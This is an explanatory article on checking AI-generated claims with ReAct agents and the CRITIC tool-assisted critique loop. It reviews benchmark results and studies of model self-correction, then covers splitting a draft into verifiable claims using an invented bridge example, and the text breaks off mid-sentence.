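# Checking AI-generated claims with ReAct agents: forming a hypothesis, searching for evidence and revising

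## How a ReAct agent works and what the first tests showed

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. It learns to do this from very large collections of writing and picks up many facts from them. It also learns what factual sentences look like, but nothing in this process guarantees that the ones it writes are true. So models produce names, dates and figures that no source supports, and these read just like the correct ones. Researchers call these made-up facts hallucinations.

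One way to catch false AI-generated claims is to let a language model look things up. A ReAct agent is a language model that alternates written reasoning with tool calls and reads each result before its next step. A checking agent uses this method to decide whether a claim is true. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false and can be understood on its own. The agent treats the claim as a hypothesis, searches for evidence for and against it, and gives a verdict. If the evidence goes against the claim, a further step can correct the text that contained it, which may come from another model or from the same one.

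ReAct combined chain-of-thought prompting with tool calls, two techniques that researchers had mostly studied separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a user shows the model a few worked examples that give the reasoning before the answer, and the model then writes out its own reasoning in the same way. This helps with arithmetic and multi-step questions, but every fact in the reasoning still comes from what the model learned in training, and a false first step can make everything after it wrong. A tool call is a command, such as a search query, that the model writes in an agreed format. Ordinary software outside the model runs the command and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

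### The loop and its notation

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, started from the textbook description of an agent. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and picks an action aₜ from a set A of permitted actions. It picks according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), a rule that assigns each action a probability given the context cₜ, and the context is everything that has happened so far:

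cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

For a language model the context is simply the text in front of it. The trouble is that getting from this text to the right action can take a good deal of work, such as comparing two dates or noticing that an article concerns the wrong person, and an agent that can only act has nowhere to do that work. ReAct makes room for it by enlarging the set of actions:

 = A ∪ L

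Here L is the space of language, which contains every possible string of text, and an action from L is called a thought. A thought doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation. It is added to the context, cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), so that the next step can build on it. In practice, the agent uses thoughts to split a question into parts, pick the useful sentence out of a search result, do simple arithmetic, rephrase a failed search, or put together the final answer.

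Since L has no limit, an agent starting from nothing could hardly learn which thoughts are worth writing. Yao and colleagues therefore used Google's PaLM-540B, a model that already wrote competent English. They left the model unchanged and put hand-written examples into its prompt, three for checking claims and six for answering questions. Adding more examples brought no improvement. Each example repeated the ReAct loop of thought, action and observation.

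The tools were crude. The agent had three actions, all of them on Wikipedia:

- `search[entity]` returned the first five sentences of the article with that title or, if no such article existed, five similar titles.
- `lookup[string]` returned the next sentence in the article that contained the string, much as the "find" function of a browser does.
- `finish[answer]` ended the run with an answer.

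Better search software existed in 2022, but the team chose this weak set of search actions to imitate a person using Wikipedia and to force the model to find the right article by explicit reasoning.

### Checking one claim

The claim-checking test was FEVER, a collection of short claims that annotators had labeled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information" based on Wikipedia. The agent received only the claim as input.

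One of the three hand-written examples checks the claim that "Beautiful" reached number two on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, in 2003. In its first thought, the agent plans to search for the song and see whether it reached that position in that year. The search for "Beautiful" finds no article with that exact title and returns a list of similar ones. In its second thought, the agent picks "Beautiful (Christina Aguilera song)" from the list. Searching for that title brings up the opening of the article, which names the singer and the 2002 album but no chart. The agent notes this in its third thought and looks up "Billboard Hot 100" within the article. It finds a sentence confirming that the song peaked at number two in the United States. In its fourth thought, the agent notes that the sentence supports the position but doesn't give the year, so it finishes with "not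 enough information".

Nobody could have written the second query in advance, because its wording came from the first result. This is the main reason to use a loop. The example also shows how much a verdict depends on where the search stops. The lookup found three matching sentences and displayed the first. Another lookup would have shown the second, which might have given the year. "Not enough information" describes the evidence the agent has read, so a reader cannot tell from the label alone whether Wikipedia lacks the information or the agent stopped searching early.

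The model's own runs on one claim show how writing out thoughts can help. The claim was that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. The ReAct agent found the film's article, noted that the film dates from 2007, and refuted the claim. A version without thoughts searched for the same title but judged the claim supported. Chain of thought, which used no search, also got it wrong, stating that the film was made in 2010.

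Searching can also hurt. FEVER labels the claim that Soyuz was part of the American space program as refuted. The agent's search for "Soyuz" led to an article about the word, a second search led to one on space policy, and the agent answered "not enough information". Using chain of thought without search, the same model stated the decisive fact that the agent never used, that Soyuz is a Russian spacecraft. But it went on to discuss Russian cooperation with NASA and answered "supported".

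### The scores

The second test, HotpotQA, consists of questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly. The results below come from a model that Google has since retired, but they remain the reference point for later work.

| Method (PaLM-540B unless noted) | FEVER, accuracy (%) | HotpotQA, exact match (%) |
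|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 57.1 | 28.7 |
| Chain of thought | 56.3 | 29.4 |
| Chain of thought, majority of 21 answers | 60.4 | 33.4 |
| Actions without thoughts | 58.9 | 25.7 |
| ReAct | 60.9 | 27.4 |
| ReAct first, majority vote as fallback | 62.0 | 35.1 |
| Majority vote first, ReAct as fallback | 64.6 | 34.2 |
| Best system trained for the task | 89.5 | 67.5 |

On FEVER, ReAct beat chain of thought by 4.6 points. Acting without thoughts gained 2.6 of those points, so adding thoughts to the searching contributed about two more. Taking the majority of 21 sampled answers, with no search, came within half a point of ReAct. On HotpotQA, ReAct scored two points below chain of thought.

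Yao and colleagues attribute the different results on the two tests to differences between the tasks. A true and a false FEVER claim may differ in a single detail, so looking it up helps. HotpotQA questions require the model to hold several facts together in the right order, and the fixed cycle of thought, action and observation interferes with this reasoning. The explanation fits the results, though the gaps are small and come from one model. All the prompting methods also scored far below the systems that other researchers had trained specifically for each task.

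### Where the runs went wrong

To explain the HotpotQA scores, the team randomly sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs each from ReAct and chain of thought and labelled them by hand. Made-up facts or reasoning steps caused 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures and 16% of chain of thought's. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the agent struggled to recover. In the remaining failures, 29% for ReAct and 28% for chain of thought, the answer was correct but worded differently from the reference answer.

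These percentages are shares of failures, and both methods failed on about 70% of questions. Applied to the whole test, they imply that chain of thought failed on roughly 40% of all questions because of made-up facts and about 11% because of reasoning errors. ReAct failed on about 34% because of reasoning errors. It made up fewer facts than chain of thought but made more reasoning errors, and it did slightly worse overall on HotpotQA.

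In a typical reasoning error, the agent kept repeating the same thought and action and never got out of the loop. Yao and colleagues suspected that the cause was their method of generating text, which always chose the most likely next word, but they did not test this.

ReAct also reached 6% of its correct answers through wrong reasoning or facts, compared with 14% for chain of thought. For example, one question asked which board game came out first, San Marco or About Time. The agent read about a district of Venice and recalled a 2013 film instead, but its answer, San Marco, was marked correct. The absence of made-up facts among ReAct's failures therefore doesn't show that searching eliminated them. The team labelled answers only for HotpotQA, so how the failures divide on FEVER, which is closer to claim checking, is unknown.

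### When to search and when to trust the model

Since the two methods failed in different ways, the team combined them. In the version that did best on FEVER, the model first answers closed-book, using only what it learned in training and no tools or documents. It samples n chains of thought, with some randomness so that they differ, and counts the final answers. If the most common answer appears fewer than n/2 times, the system discards the vote and starts a ReAct run, because disagreement among the samples suggests that the model does not reliably know the answer.

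With n = 21, the search starts when the leading answer has ten votes or fewer. FEVER has only three possible verdicts, and if the votes fall on just two of them, one must get at least eleven. The agent therefore searches Wikipedia only when all three verdicts have received votes. A split of eleven for "supported" and ten for "refuted" counts as agreement, so the agent doesn't search. It also doesn't search when the model makes the same mistake in every sample, although a search could correct it.

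Even so, the rule raised the FEVER score to 64.6, the best prompting result in the study. On HotpotQA, the reverse order worked best, scoring 35.1. In that order, the agent searches first, and the system falls back on the majority vote if the agent has not finished within seven steps (five on FEVER). Longer runs would have helped little, because only about 1% of the runs with correct answers used the full number of steps. With three to five samples, either combination matched the score that voting alone reached with 21.

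### Do the thoughts do the work?

ReAct's most impressive results came from tasks other than fact checking. In ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent carries out household tasks such as finding a knife, cleaning it and putting it on a countertop, the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of games and the best prompt without thoughts in 45%. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) argues that the agent succeeds because the examples in its prompt closely resemble the task, and that the interleaved thoughts matter little. The researchers tested this by rewriting the examples without changing the games. They later published a longer, peer-reviewed version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), which added a shopping task and a comparison with agents that had no thoughts.

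The first set of changes was to the thoughts in the examples. Moving them all to the start of each example, before the agent had any results to respond to, raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate from 27.6% to 46.6% but lowered Claude Opus's from 56.6% to 50%. Replacing the thoughts with generic encouragement, such as advice to take a deep breath, left most models about the same or somewhat better, though Claude Opus fell to 30%. Without thoughts, one version of GPT-4 won 70% of its games, compared with 26.7% with ReAct, while Claude Opus and GPT-3.5-Instruct did better with thoughts.

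Changing the examples lowered performance far more. When both examples came from a different household task, every model's score fell below 7%, although the tasks share most of their actions. Replacing the names of objects and places in the examples with synonyms cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 27.6% to 1.6%.

The evidence that the models depend on close examples is stronger than the evidence that thoughts contribute nothing. Every model did far worse without close examples, but one of the five lost nearly half its successes when the thoughts were empty. The scoring measures format-following as well as reasoning. GPT-4o failed every game under every prompt because it wrote explanations around its commands, which the game could not process. The results for GPT-4 and Claude Opus are based on only 60 games.

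Verma and colleagues studied only planning and explicitly set aside FEVER and HotpotQA, so there is no direct evidence on how far their objection applies to claim checking. Part of it plausibly does apply. The three FEVER examples contain one claim for each verdict, all short encyclopedic statements like those the agent then had to check, and Yao and colleagues never tried examples of a different kind. Thoughts also added just two points on FEVER, so they may matter less than the method's name implies.

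Other parts of the critique do not transfer as easily to checking claims. In a household game, an agent can write the whole plan at the start because the kitchen doesn't change and the steps are always the same: find the object, take it, put it somewhere. A checking agent often cannot choose its second query until it has read the first result, as in the song example. More important, the critique is about thoughts and examples, so it gives no reason to doubt that outside text helps a model judge a claim. On FEVER, searching without thoughts did better than reasoning without search.

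### From prompt examples to training

Developers now train tool use into models and seldom teach it through examples in a prompt, so the worry about examples matters much less. The ReAct study had already shown the benefit of training with two smaller versions of PaLM, of 8 and 62 billion parameters. With these models, ReAct prompting was the worst of the four methods compared on HotpotQA. After the team fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, ReAct became the best. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion model.

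*Tool-R1* (September 2025) lists three established ways of teaching models to use tools: prompting, with ReAct as the first general example; fine-tuning on sampled runs; and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful runs. A table in the survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) shows the shift from prompting to reinforcement learning, with ReAct under the former and 2025 search agents, such as Search-R1 and DeepResearcher, under the latter. The developer MiniMax (2026) used reinforcement learning to train its M2 models for tasks with hundreds of alternating reasoning and action steps. Prompts have become shorter as a result. The system prompt in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) contains the model's role, the format for tool calls and an instruction to answer directly when no tool applies.

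The ReAct loop is still in use, but researchers are again asking how useful the thoughts are. In the original format, every thought stays in the context permanently. Some providers of current models now delete the reasoning from earlier turns to shorten the input, and several groups measured the effect in 2026. In *DeepTool* (2026), keeping earlier thoughts improved results on all seven benchmarks. On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest, accuracy was 30.0% with them and 25.8% without. By contrast, *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) tested agents across 80 tasks in coding, office work, security and web use, and found that deleting all earlier reasoning cut the input by about 63% without lowering the score in any of the four groups.

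*Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) suggests why such findings conflict. The researchers tested eight models on multi-turn conversations that required calling software functions, once with the reasoning from earlier turns and once without it. Both runs kept the earlier actions and their results. Removing the reasoning changed the success rate by about three percentage points or less for five of the models. Size evidently does not predict the effect, since one 32-billion-parameter model fell from 51.8% to 0.5% while two others of the same size hardly changed. A weak 14-billion-parameter model improved from 0.9% to 4.9%.

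These experiments varied the model's memory of its earlier reasoning. In all of them the model could still reason before its next action, and none involved checking claims. For someone building a checking agent, the practical lesson is to test the particular model version. Li and colleagues propose running it on 200 tasks with the earlier reasoning and 200 without, which takes about a day on two processors. A test of that size detects a collapse in performance but can easily miss a loss of a few points.

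## Why a model needs outside evidence to correct itself

Every search makes a ReAct loop slower and more expensive. A cheaper option is intrinsic self-correction, in which a model looks for mistakes in its own answer and revises it, without tools or any hint about whether the answer was right.

To correct itself, a model must detect an error and then produce a better answer. If it fails to detect errors, it leaves wrong answers in place and may change right ones. Correction can also fail after detection succeeds, as when the model rightly doubts a date but replaces it with another wrong one. A final accuracy score doesn't show which step failed, so researchers have tried to measure detection and correction separately.

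### The early negative results

Early studies reported that models improved considerably by criticising their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reran several of these experiments in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* and found that the gains came from the experimental set-up. In two of the studies, the program compared each answer with the reference answer and ended the review as soon as the two matched. This is an oracle setting, in which the system is given information it could not have in real use.

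The team ran the review both ways, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and HotpotQA.

| Accuracy (%) | First answer | Review with oracle | One unaided review | Two unaided reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
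| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Without the oracle, no model improved on any test. GPT-4 was given 200 questions or fewer per test, so the smaller losses could be due to chance, but GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA was too large for that. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them. They also tried more neutral requests on two other models, and none improved the results.

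Another earlier success of self-correction came from a weak first prompt. The model had to write a text containing 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the review prompt made it clear that all of them had to appear. Having the model review its own draft seemed to raise coverage from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, the first drafts covered 81.8% of the concepts, and review lowered this to 75.1%.

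These results show that unaided review failed, but not whether the models failed to find their mistakes or failed to correct them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning on simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake in each, if there was one. Then they asked five models to identify the step with the first mistake or say that there was no mistake. The best model, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time. Human annotators with no special training agreed with each other almost perfectly on the tasks they marked.

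To test correction, the team told Google's PaLM 2 where its first mistake was. The model rewrote that step, trying up to eight times to get a different one, and continued from there. On a task that involved tracking shuffled objects, this corrected 43.9% of the wrong answers but made 6.7% of the right ones wrong. Restarting from a random step corrected 20.4%, so some of the benefit came from trying again. Giving the model the location still more than doubled the share corrected, which suggests that finding the mistake was the main obstacle.

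Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no convincing case of a model improving its answers through prompting alone, except on tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately. Self-correction also worked when reliable feedback came from outside the model, or when developers had trained a model to give feedback, often on more than 100,000 examples.

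The survey also covers whether a comparison is fair. If a system can search while correcting but not while drafting, a higher score may show only that search helps. The draft might have been just as good if the model had searched before writing it.

### Newer evidence on both sides

Recent studies disagree about unaided review. In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested five models that answer without a long stretch of reasoning first on college-level problems in materials science. Each model gave an answer, looked for problems in it and revised it. Review turned 342 right answers wrong and 233 wrong answers right, which lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. In 69.6% of the answers that became wrong, the model had found a problem that did not exist. The models also missed real errors, leaving unchanged 56.1% of the wrong answers that stayed wrong.

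The same five models also answered the questions using Python code. Four gained between 0.7 and 2.7 points, and GPT-4.1's score stayed level. The models used the code to work out answers rather than to check drafts, so the gains show that Python helped with calculation but provide little evidence about whether tools help models review their answers.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, got much better results from unaided review, which improved the average score of five models on every benchmark. The largest gains came on SAT problems, which ask for a combination of true and false values that makes a logical formula true. Finding such a combination can be very hard, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula. Mistral Large's score rose from 34.6% to 65.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%. Review made a correct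 answer wrong on at most 2.1% of all SAT problems for any model.

Gains were smaller on other tasks. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, all five models improved by 1.2 to 7 points, but only two of the gains were statistically significant. Two models got slightly worse on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result.

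*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) is the study that best separates detecting errors from correcting them. It measured how often each of five models changed its answers on a four-option mathematics test. The models changed wrong answers roughly three to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect errors. Yet accuracy hardly changed, partly because most first answers were right, so even a low rate of changes to right answers could cancel out the corrections.

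The researchers then told each model only whether its first answer was right or wrong, so the model had to correct its errors but not detect them. After a wrong answer, picking at random from the other three options would be right 33.3% of the time.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected after being told they were wrong (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2 |
| GPT-4o | 33.4 |
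| Mistral Large | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.8 |

Only two models clearly beat blind guessing, and two did far worse. The models kept an answer at least 97% of the time when told it was right. The hint raised every model's accuracy by 1.1 to 7.4 points over unaided review, but for the weaker models much of the gain came from keeping right answers.

How well a model corrects an error depends on how much information the feedback contains, which explains why these results seem to contradict those of Tyen and colleagues, who found that models could correct errors they were told about. Their model was told which step was wrong and had to write a different one, whereas Tao and colleagues gave a single bit of information. A passage that states the right date contains more information than either kind of hint.

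### Why the studies disagree

The most important difference is whether the question contains everything needed to check the answer, as a SAT formula does. A materials science problem often depends on a formula or property that the question doesn't state, so checking the solution takes nearly the same knowledge as finding it. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easily answers to each BBEH task could be checked. Tasks rated easier to check tended to show larger gains from review (a rank correlation of 0.65).

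The effect of review also depends on starting accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, each of the five models got between 66% and 90% of its first answers wrong, so most changes could do no harm. On MatSciBench, about two thirds of the first answers were right, and review lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on easy questions and 1.1 on hard ones. But starting accuracy can't explain the SAT results, since Claude Haiku began with three quarters of its answers right and changed none of them to wrong ones.

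The studies also used different comparisons. Tao and colleagues ran each test ten times and compared review with answering the question again from scratch. On the mathematics test, four of the five models showed no significant difference and Claude 3.5 did worse with review. They state that review never produced a significant gain, but their results include one, for Claude 3.5 on questions about the order of events (from 53.0% to 54.8%). Stav and colleagues compared review only with the first answer, and a majority vote might have used the extra computation better. Huang and colleagues found that voting did better in an experiment where copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers. With nine responses per question, this debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and a simple vote scored 88.2%.

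The prompt's wording also affected the results. Tao and colleagues presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree, which may have encouraged changes. When they repeated one test, on rating film reviews, with a prompt that allowed a change only if the model could name a specific error, the losses shrank but didn't disappear. Newer models also lost points on the mathematics test, 0.4 for GPT-5-mini and 1.1 for GPT-5.2.

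More thinking can bring out what a question already implies, even without outside information. Tao and colleagues' general conclusion that review without such information cannot reduce uncertainty about the right answer is therefore too strong. The SAT results contradict it, and so do the results from the people in their own study, who had no outside information either. Their average accuracy on the mathematics test rose from 83.0% to 88.0% on the second pass.

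A model generally needs outside evidence to correct a factual claim. It can't work out the year a bridge opened from the question alone, for example. A second attempt without evidence can help a little, because the model may recall a fact it missed on the first. But if it learned the wrong year in training, or never learned the year at all, rereading its answer cannot supply the correct one.

### CRITIC, a loop that checks a draft with tools

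*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao et al., 2023) introduced what became the standard way to bring outside evidence into the review. The method takes a question x, a prompt p with worked examples, a set of tools T and a maximum number of rounds n. A single model M does all the writing, without being retrained.

1. **Draft.** The model answers the question: y₀ ∼ M(p, x). For factual questions, it uses chain of thought and no search.
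2. **Critique.** The model uses the tools to examine the current answer and writes a critique: cᵢ ∼ M(p, x, yᵢ, T). The tool results become part of the critique.
3. **Stopping rule.** If the critique finds the answer correct, the loop ends and returns yᵢ.
4. **Correction.** Otherwise the model writes a new answer with the old one and the critique in view: yᵢ₊₁ ∼ M(p, x, yᵢ, cᵢ). The loop goes back to step 2 and ends after n corrections at the latest.

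The symbol ∼ means that the text on the left is a sample of what the model writes, given the material in brackets.

For factual questions, the team allowed up to three corrections and stopped earlier if the answer stayed the same twice in a row. The critique step is a small ReAct loop with up to seven interactions, starting from the question "What's the problem with the above answer?" The model first considers whether the answer is plausible, for example whether it gives a name when the question calls for one. Then it uses Google to check whether the answer is true. The search tool opens the top result and returns at most 400 characters from it.

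In one run, a model was asked who heads the fire service in Hertfordshire, an English county, and its draft answer named Darryl Keen. It first searched for the question, but the page it found didn't name the chief. It then searched for its draft answer as a statement and found that Keen had held the post until July 2021. That date led it to search a third time, and it found that Alex Woodman had taken over in September 2021. The final answer gave both names with their dates. The model couldn't have found this change by rereading its draft, because it had never learned about it. The benchmark still marked the answer wrong because its reference answer was out of date.

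### How much the search added

Gou and colleagues took 500 questions from each of three tests: TriviaQA, HotpotQA and AmbigNQ, which accepts several answers when a question is ambiguous. The scores below are for the early 2023 version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5.

| Method (ChatGPT, exact match, %) | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (the draft) | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 |
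| Majority of 10 answers, no search | 52.6 | 75.4 | 35.8 |
| ReAct | 52.0 | 63.7 | 39.1 |
| CRITIC without search | 55.2 | 73.5 | 33.1 |
| CRITIC with search | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |
| ReAct draft, then CRITIC | 60.4 | 75.5 | 37.9 |
| CRITIC with search, oracle setting | 69.6 | 80.9 | 44.3 |

In the version of CRITIC without search, the model had to write the "evidence" itself. This self-written evidence raised the score on AmbigNQ by 3.4 points, and real search results added another 6.8. On HotpotQA, nearly all of the gain came from search. On TriviaQA, CRITIC did no better than a majority vote that used no search. With 500 questions per test, differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

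Gou and colleagues found that search also helped ChatGPT judge whether its own answers were right. On HotpotQA, its judgements were correct 54.0% of the time without search and 76.5% with it. On TriviaQA, they were correct 83.8% of the time without search and 88.2% with it. Calling every TriviaQA answer right would have been correct 86.4% of the time, which is better than ChatGPT did without search. The comparison slightly favours search, because ChatGPT wrote a full critique before judging when it had search but judged immediately when it didn't.

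The oracle setting shows how much imperfect detection lowers the score. The system uses the same model, prompts and search tool, but corrects only answers already known to be wrong. This raises the AmbigNQ score from 62.0 to 69.6, mainly because the ordinary loop makes some right answers worse and the oracle prevents that. No one has an oracle in practice, so 62.0 is the figure to expect from the method.

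A model can also fail to correct an error after it has been detected. Even with the oracle, CRITIC corrected only about 37% of the wrong AmbigNQ drafts. Sometimes the search found nothing useful or the model misread what it found.

All of these figures are imprecise because they rely on exact matching. The team checked a random sample of HotpotQA cases by hand. In 49% of those that CRITIC had apparently got wrong, its answer was acceptable or the reference answer was wrong or outdated. Real damage to the answer accounted for 10% of these apparent failures, and made-up or misread facts for 7%.

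Apparent corrections can also be misleading. One question asked which screenwriter of the film *Evolution* had also co-written a film starring Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. The loop changed "David Diamond" to "David Weissman", which the paper presents as correcting a false fact. But the search results credit both men with both films, so the draft's answer was acceptable, and the change only made it match the reference answer.

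### When the tool cannot see the error

For mathematics problems, the model drafted a short Python program. The tool, an interpreter, ran the program and returned its result or an error message. The model could make up to four corrections. The team used the tests GSM8K, SVAMP (short arithmetic word problems) and TabMWP (problems based on tables), and also ran them on text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model of the time.

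| Accuracy (%) | First program | Review without interpreter | CRITIC | CRITIC, oracle setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, GSM8K | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 83.9 |
| ChatGPT, SVAMP | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 89.0 |
| ChatGPT, TabMWP | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 94.0 |
| text-davinci-003, GSM8K | 70.1 | 68.3 | 72.2 | 77.4 |
| text-davinci-003, SVAMP | 84.0 | 80.7 | 80.7 | 91.0 |
| text-davinci-003, TabMWP | 64.6 | 84.9 | 87.6 | 95.0 |

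Most of the gain on TabMWP came without the interpreter. This fits the pattern in the newer studies, since a word problem contains everything needed to check the solution. The TabMWP results are therefore weaker evidence for tools than the results on factual questions.

On SVAMP, text-davinci-003 lost 3.3 points both with and without the interpreter. In the oracle setting, the same procedure gained 7 points. The model could therefore repair a fair number of wrong programs, but it broke even more correct ones, and the interpreter didn't prevent this.

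In an analysis of ChatGPT's errors on GSM8K, only 21 of 363 wrong programs failed to run. In 281 cases, the program ran and returned a believable number, but the model had misinterpreted the problem or left out a condition. An interpreter can't detect such a mistake because it only runs the calculation as written. CRITIC corrected 26.7% of these programs, compared with 57.4% of those that returned an absurd result, such as a negative number of objects. It also made 41 correct programs wrong. These results suggest that outside feedback helps only if it bears on the mistake, so a search result on the right topic doesn't help if it leaves out the disputed fact.

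### Why drafting first beat searching first

On TriviaQA, CRITIC scored 75.1 and ReAct 63.7, although both used ChatGPT and the same search tool. With chain of thought and no search, ChatGPT scored 72.9, more than ReAct did with it, so search does not explain CRITIC's lead. A ReAct agent builds its answer from what it finds, so a poor search result can lead it to a wrong answer even when the model could have answered correctly without searching. CRITIC starts from the model's own answer and changes it only if the critique gives a reason to.

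A draft also makes searching easier. Searching with the question about the fire service led to a page without the name, while the draft gave the model a specific statement to look up. This may be why CRITIC also improved ReAct's answers, raising scores from 63.7 to 75.5 on TriviaQA and from 52.0 to 60.4 on AmbigNQ. These results also meet the fairness condition of Kamoi and colleagues, because the model could search both while drafting and while correcting. The gains therefore come from checking an answer, not just from having a search engine.

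The advantage depends on what the model already knows. On HotpotQA, where ChatGPT's closed-book answers were right only a third of the time, ReAct beat chain of thought by 6.4 points and came within 1.2 points of CRITIC. Checking ReAct's answers lowered the score slightly, from 39.1 to 37.9.

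## Splitting a draft into claims and choosing a tool for each

CRITIC worked partly because a draft gives the model something definite to look up. But most drafts make many statements, and one search is seldom enough to check them all. A checking agent therefore starts by splitting the draft into claims. It treats each claim as a hypothesis with its own evidence and verdict, so it can find one false date and leave nine true statements unchanged.

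This example draft describes two invented bridges: "The Velmere Bridge opened in 1931. Anna Reed designed it. At 412 metres it is 15 per cent longer than the 350-metre Ostrin Bridge."

### From sentences to claims

The three sentences contain five claims:

1. The Velmere Bridge opened in 1931.
2. Anna Reed designed the Velmere Bridge.
3. The Velmere Bridge is 412 metres long.
4. The Ostrin Bridge is 350 metres long.
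5. The Velmere Bridge is 15 per cent longer than the Ostrin Bridge.

The last sentence becomes three claims because each part can be wrong independently. The parts also need different evidence, since the lengths come from records and the percentage from arithmetic.

The agent also has to replace "it" with the name of the bridge, since a search for "Anna Reed designed it" would find nothing useful. FActScore, an early method for checking model-written biographies, skipped this step. It extracted the claim "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. The missing name did little harm because FActScore compared every claim with one Wikipedia article chosen in advance, rather than searching the web.

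Some systems split a draft into claims, then have a model rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) combines the two steps. Its model receives the sentence to split, up to three sentences before it, one after it and the user's question, and writes claims that make sense alone.

VeriScore also leaves out content that no evidence could settle, such as advice, fiction and subjective opinions. It extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with the details, such as time and place, that identify it. When GPT-4 did the extraction, it found about two such claims per sentence in model-written biographies and almost none (0.03) in short stories. If the bridge draft had called Velmere the loveliest and longest bridge in the valley, the agent would keep only the claim about its length.

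Not every checkable claim is worth checking. Song and colleagues found that an earlier system had extracted "3.2 is a number" and four overlapping claims about one museum, including one that it is a place. Such claims waste searches, and duplicates count the same fact several times in a score. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) cites a cost of about two US cents per claim even with cheap services, and a long answer can contain hundreds of claims. It makes sense to start with claims that a reader might act on or that other claims depend on. In the bridge draft, this means checking the lengths before the percentage, because correct arithmetic doesn't make the percentage right if a length is wrong.

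### How splitting can change a claim

A splitter can lose the detail that makes a statement false. Suppose a draft says that the Velmere Bridge opened in 1931 and is a certain percentage longer than the Ostrin Bridge. The claim "The Velmere Bridge is longer than the Ostrin Bridge" is true, but it leaves out the percentage. "The Velmere Bridge dates from 1931" leaves out the opening. If builders finished the bridge that year but it opened later, the evidence would support this claim even though the draft was wrong.

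The splitter should preserve the direction of a comparison. Suppose the draft says that the Velmere Bridge is 15 per cent longer than the Ostrin Bridge, and the splitter writes that the two lengths "differ by 15 per cent". A calculator could confirm the splitter's version, because Ostrin is 15 per cent shorter than Velmere (62/412 = 0.150), but it would not follow that Velmere is 15 per cent longer than Ostrin.

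Some statements lose part of their meaning however carefully the model splits them. Song and colleagues give the example that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. He may have won and had that reputation without the win having caused it, so a checker that confirms both facts has not checked the link between them. Long claims of this kind are common in explanatory writing and are the hardest to find evidence for.

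*TriQua* (2026) tries to avoid the loss by giving each claim a fixed structure. A basic statement links two things, as in "Velmere Bridge, opened, 1931", and any qualifiers stay attached to it instead of becoming separate claims. This suits dates and places, but a causal link like the one in the karate example may still be hard to express.

Splitters also add or change information. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes a claim that attributed the Curiosity rover to NASA, which the source text never mentioned. The attribution is true, but a checker that confirms it has tested the splitter's knowledge rather than the text. In another claim, the splitter took the phrase "these technologies" to mean the wrong ones. In the bridge draft, a splitter might add "the engineer" before Anna Reed's name. If Reed turned out to be an architect, the agent would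 report an error that isn't in the draft.

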